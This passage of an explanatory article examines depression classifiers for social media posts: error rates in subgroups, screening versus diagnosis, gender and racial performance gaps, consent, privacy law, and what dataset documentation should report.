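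An average can also hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose 500 of the 8,690 Americans without depression in the example are carers or campaigners who often write about depression. At the average error rate, the classifier would flag 100 of them. If its training negatives included nobody like them, it might flag 400. It would then be wrong about four in five of this group, but overall precision would fall only from 38% to 34%. Researchers would probably miss this unless they tested the group separately.

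### Early help

Many people with depression go without treatment. Brody and Hughes found that only 39.3% of those with depression had received counselling or therapy in the previous 12 months. A service that reached some of the others early could do a lot of good.

A classifier can be useful for screening even if most of the people it flags do not have depression. In the American example, a service could invite the 2,786 flagged users to fill in a questionnaire. The invitations would reach 1,048 people with depression, compared with about 365 if the service chose the same number of users at random. The questionnaire would then correct many of the wrong flags before anyone acted on them. Sunny Rai, who led a study of depression and language on Facebook, says in Medical Xpress' *AI analysis of social media language predicts depression severity for white Americans* (2024) that such models cannot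 diagnose mental disorders but show promise for screening.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the classifier is weaker. With the 38% sensitivity and 75% specificity of Kelley and colleagues' questionnaire classifier, 19% of the people flagged in the American example would be depressed, not much more than the 13% expected from random invitations.

The classifier with 80% sensitivity misses 262 of the 1,310 depressed Americans, so a service should never refuse someone help because the classifier did not flag them.

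### Public-health monitoring

Mistakes about individuals matter less when the aim is to track changes across a population. Science News' *Language models may miss signs of depression in Black people's Facebook posts* reports that researchers and health officials have been testing programs that could give early warning of a rise in depression.

False positives can obscure a real change in prevalence. According to Brody and Hughes, the prevalence of depression in the United States rose 60%, from 8.2% in 2013–2014 to 13.1% in 2021–2023. The classifier in the example would have flagged 24.9% of people in the first period and 27.9% in the second, an increase of only 12%.

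If health officials know the error rates, they can recover the true prevalence from f, the share of people flagged:

p = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the second period, this gives (0.279 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1), or about 13%. The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If the share of people without depression who are wrongly flagged rose from 20% to 23.2%, perhaps because of a new joke or an awareness campaign, the share of people flagged would rise by the same amount even if depression had not changed. Anyone monitoring a population this way needs to keep checking the classifier on fresh, carefully labelled samples.

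### Errors that differ by gender

The best recent evidence on gender concerns emotions, not depression. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.7 million English posts from TalkLife, a platform where people tag each post with their mood. These tags let the researchers compare a classifier's output with what users said they felt, rather than with an annotator's guess.

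The researchers planned and registered most of the analysis in advance. Classifiers mistook negative posts for positive ones, or the reverse, significantly more often for men in all 18 combinations of classifier and sentiment, and more often for men in 43 of 45 combinations of classifier and emotion. No combination showed significantly more errors for women. The researchers later added language models, which followed the same pattern, but privacy rules prevented tests of larger commercial models.

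This could distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a group of women and a group of men express an emotion equally often, but a classifier misses a share e of the women's posts and e + Δ of the men's. The emotion will appear more common among the women by

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

If the classifier misses 20% of the women's posts and 28% of the men's, k is 11%. That is nearly as large as the 12% increase in flags from the rise in American depression, although mixed groups would show a smaller effect. Smirnov and colleagues found that k was above 10% in 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood tag. Its highest value was about 50%. Loneliness was among the moods with the largest gaps.

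Annotators' mistakes may be part of the cause. In a separate dataset of 1,001 descriptions of emotional events, 27.8% of the labels annotators gave to men's texts named the wrong emotion, compared with 23.6% for women's texts. A model trained on such labels could learn these mistakes, but men's texts may also contain fewer clues to the writer's emotion.

If depression classifiers miss men in the same way, they will be least helpful to a group that already gets less treatment. Brody and Hughes found that 33.2% of males with depression had received counselling or therapy, compared with 43.0% of females.

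### Errors that differ by race and country

Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, trained depression classifiers on two Twitter datasets of people with self-reported diagnoses and matched controls. Neither dataset recorded race, so they inferred it from the text of the tweets and kept only the users whose race they could infer most confidently. Because so few of these users were Black, Asian or Hispanic, they combined the three groups into one, people of colour.

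On the 2015 shared-task data, F1 was 0.41 for women of colour, compared with 0.77 for white women and 0.76 for men of colour. On a larger dataset of 2,800 users, women of colour had the highest score and men of colour the lowest. The middle column of the table shows these results, and the last column shows the results when the researchers trained on equal numbers of people from each group.

| Group | F1, all training data | F1, equal numbers |
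|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The reversal between datasets suggests that small samples are part of the problem. The shared-task training data contained no Hispanic men. Using equal numbers narrowed the gap between white men and men of colour from 0.38 to 0.20, but mostly by making the classifier worse for white men. A gentler adjustment, matching the groups to national estimates of depression, raised F1 for men of colour to about 0.55 and lowered it for white men to 0.74.

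In *Qualitative Analysis of Depression Models by Demographics*, Aguirre and Dredze (2021) looked for topics that could explain the errors. Among men of colour in the larger dataset, tweets about the boy bands One Direction and 5 Seconds of Summer were much more common in the depression group than in the control group, while mental health was not among the depression group's leading topics. A classifier trained on these users could easily label someone as depressed because of their taste in music. In the shared-task data, African American English was one of the topics most closely linked to errors, especially for women of colour. Aguirre and Dredze suspect that the model was oversensitive to it because the data contained so few examples.

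Both studies relied on people who had announced a diagnosis, and some groups may be more willing to do that than others. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, avoided this problem by using PHQ-9 scores. They recruited 868 American Facebook users, half of them Black and half White, matched on age and gender. They trained one model on each group and measured how well its predictions correlated with the scores.

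| Trained on | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White participants explained about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores but less than 2% in Black participants' scores. Training on Black participants did not help, so adding more Black users to a dataset may not be enough to close the gap. Use of "I", one of the best-known signs of depression, rose with depression among White participants but stayed level among Black participants, who used the word more overall.

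Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in ways they did not measure. De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests another explanation, which is that Facebook posts are public and people who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness have more reason to share their feelings only in private. If De Freitas is right, a classifier for public posts will have trouble finding these users however good its labels are.

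Newer models have not closed the racial gap. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) reports that classifiers using text embeddings scored lower on every measure for African American and Hispanic participants than for White participants. Large language models did better than the embeddings, but differences between groups remained.

Performance also varies by geography. *Diverse Perspectives, Divergent Models* (2024) took models trained on standard datasets and tested them on Twitter users from seven countries. The models did worse on users from the Global South than on those from the Global North. Language models generalised better than logistic regression but still had significant gaps in performance.

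### Consent and misuse

Few researchers ask permission from the people whose posts they analyse. Tang and colleagues found that fewer than 12% of the 67 studies they reviewed reported approval from an ethics board, and only 36% described safeguards such as anonymisation. They also warn that others can sometimes re-identify people in anonymised data. Classifiers from studies with better ethical practices did not score lower, so accuracy is not a good reason to skip those practices.

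Commercial use has already begun. Aguirre and colleagues noted in 2021 that Bark, which sells an app for parents to monitor their children, was using computational methods to monitor mental health. When such an app wrongly flags a child, the flag goes to someone with power over that child. Even a correct flag may reveal something the child had chosen not to say.

Insurers, employers and advertisers already act on inferences drawn from personal data. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes insurers that use credit scores to set premiums, software that analyses video interviews to judge job applicants, and social media companies that sell advertisers access to inferred interests. None of these examples involves a depression classifier.

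Engelmann and Nissenbaum's main argument is that such inferences are often much weaker than their makers claim. They are responding to "privacy nihilism", the view that AI can infer everything from everything, which would make it pointless for the law to give special protection to sensitive data. They call the underlying mistake conceptual overfitting, and find it at three stages:

1. **Collecting data.** Developers use whatever is easy to get, such as social media posts, without first deciding what evidence of the condition would look like.
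2. **Making labels.** They reduce a complex condition to something convenient, such as one questionnaire score.
3. **Testing.** They treat high accuracy on a chosen dataset as proof that the model detects the condition.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum give the example of a study that paid online workers to complete the CES-D, then used the colours in their Instagram photos to predict who was depressed. Clinicians diagnose depression by combining interviews, medical history and examinations, with questionnaires to support the diagnosis. Engelmann and Nissenbaum see no reason to accept colour as a substitute for this process.

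This is a strong objection to using a classifier for diagnosis, and Kelley and colleagues' weak results support it. It is less convincing against screening, where a model only has to find people worth assessing properly. The Instagram researchers wrote of "early screening".

Weak inferences can also do harm. In the American example, 38% of flagged people are depressed, compared with 3.6% of the others. A doctor can conclude little about any one patient from that difference, but an insurer could profit by charging everyone in the flagged group more, even though most of them are not depressed.

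### What the law and platforms allow

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about a person's health unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public. A public tweet announcing the author's own diagnosis arguably falls under the public-data exception. A prediction based on tweets about sleep is harder to justify this way, because the author never published the conclusion. Article 35 also requires organisations to assess the risks before they process health data on a large scale.

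American law is less uniform. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most healthcare providers and their contractors, so it generally does not cover a social media company that studies its users' posts. California's Consumer Privacy Act is broader and treats inferences used to build a profile of someone as personal information. Engelmann and Nissenbaum add that Canada gives health data stronger protection and that China's list of sensitive data includes medical records and anything about children under 14.

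Platforms set their own conditions on how a classifier can be used. In 2023, Twitter's developer rules prohibited developers from inferring a user's health, but allowed aggregate analysis that stored no personal data. A classifier could therefore be used to count posts about depression, but not to label individual accounts.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum want to keep legal categories such as health data, but argue that the law should also consider who receives information and for what purpose. The law could then distinguish between different uses of the same type of data. For example, a person might gladly let a clinic screen their posts but object strongly if an employer ran the same classifier.

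### What a dataset description should disclose

People who adopt a dataset can judge these questions only if its creators explain how they made the labels. Many papers omit basic details. In Tang and colleagues' review, only 27.4% of model results were reported with both a sample size and either full counts of correct and incorrect predictions or an AUC. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 studies and found that about 80% used non-random samples and over 90% relied on English text.

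A useful description would state:

- **Meaning:** what a positive label says, and whether it applies to a post or a person.
- **Source:** the exact search patterns, questionnaire cut-off or annotation instructions, with the level of agreement between annotators.
- **Negatives:** where they came from, whom the rules excluded, and how many are carers, campaigners or people with other illnesses.
- **Timing:** the dates of the posts and of any diagnosis or assessment.
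- **Removed text:** which posts and words the creators deleted, and whether they did the same for both groups.
- **People:** country, language, age, gender and race where known, and whether users reported these details or a program inferred them.
- **Prevalence:** the share of positives in the data and in the population where the classifier will run.
- **Permission:** what users agreed to, which ethics board approved the work, and which uses the creators rule out.
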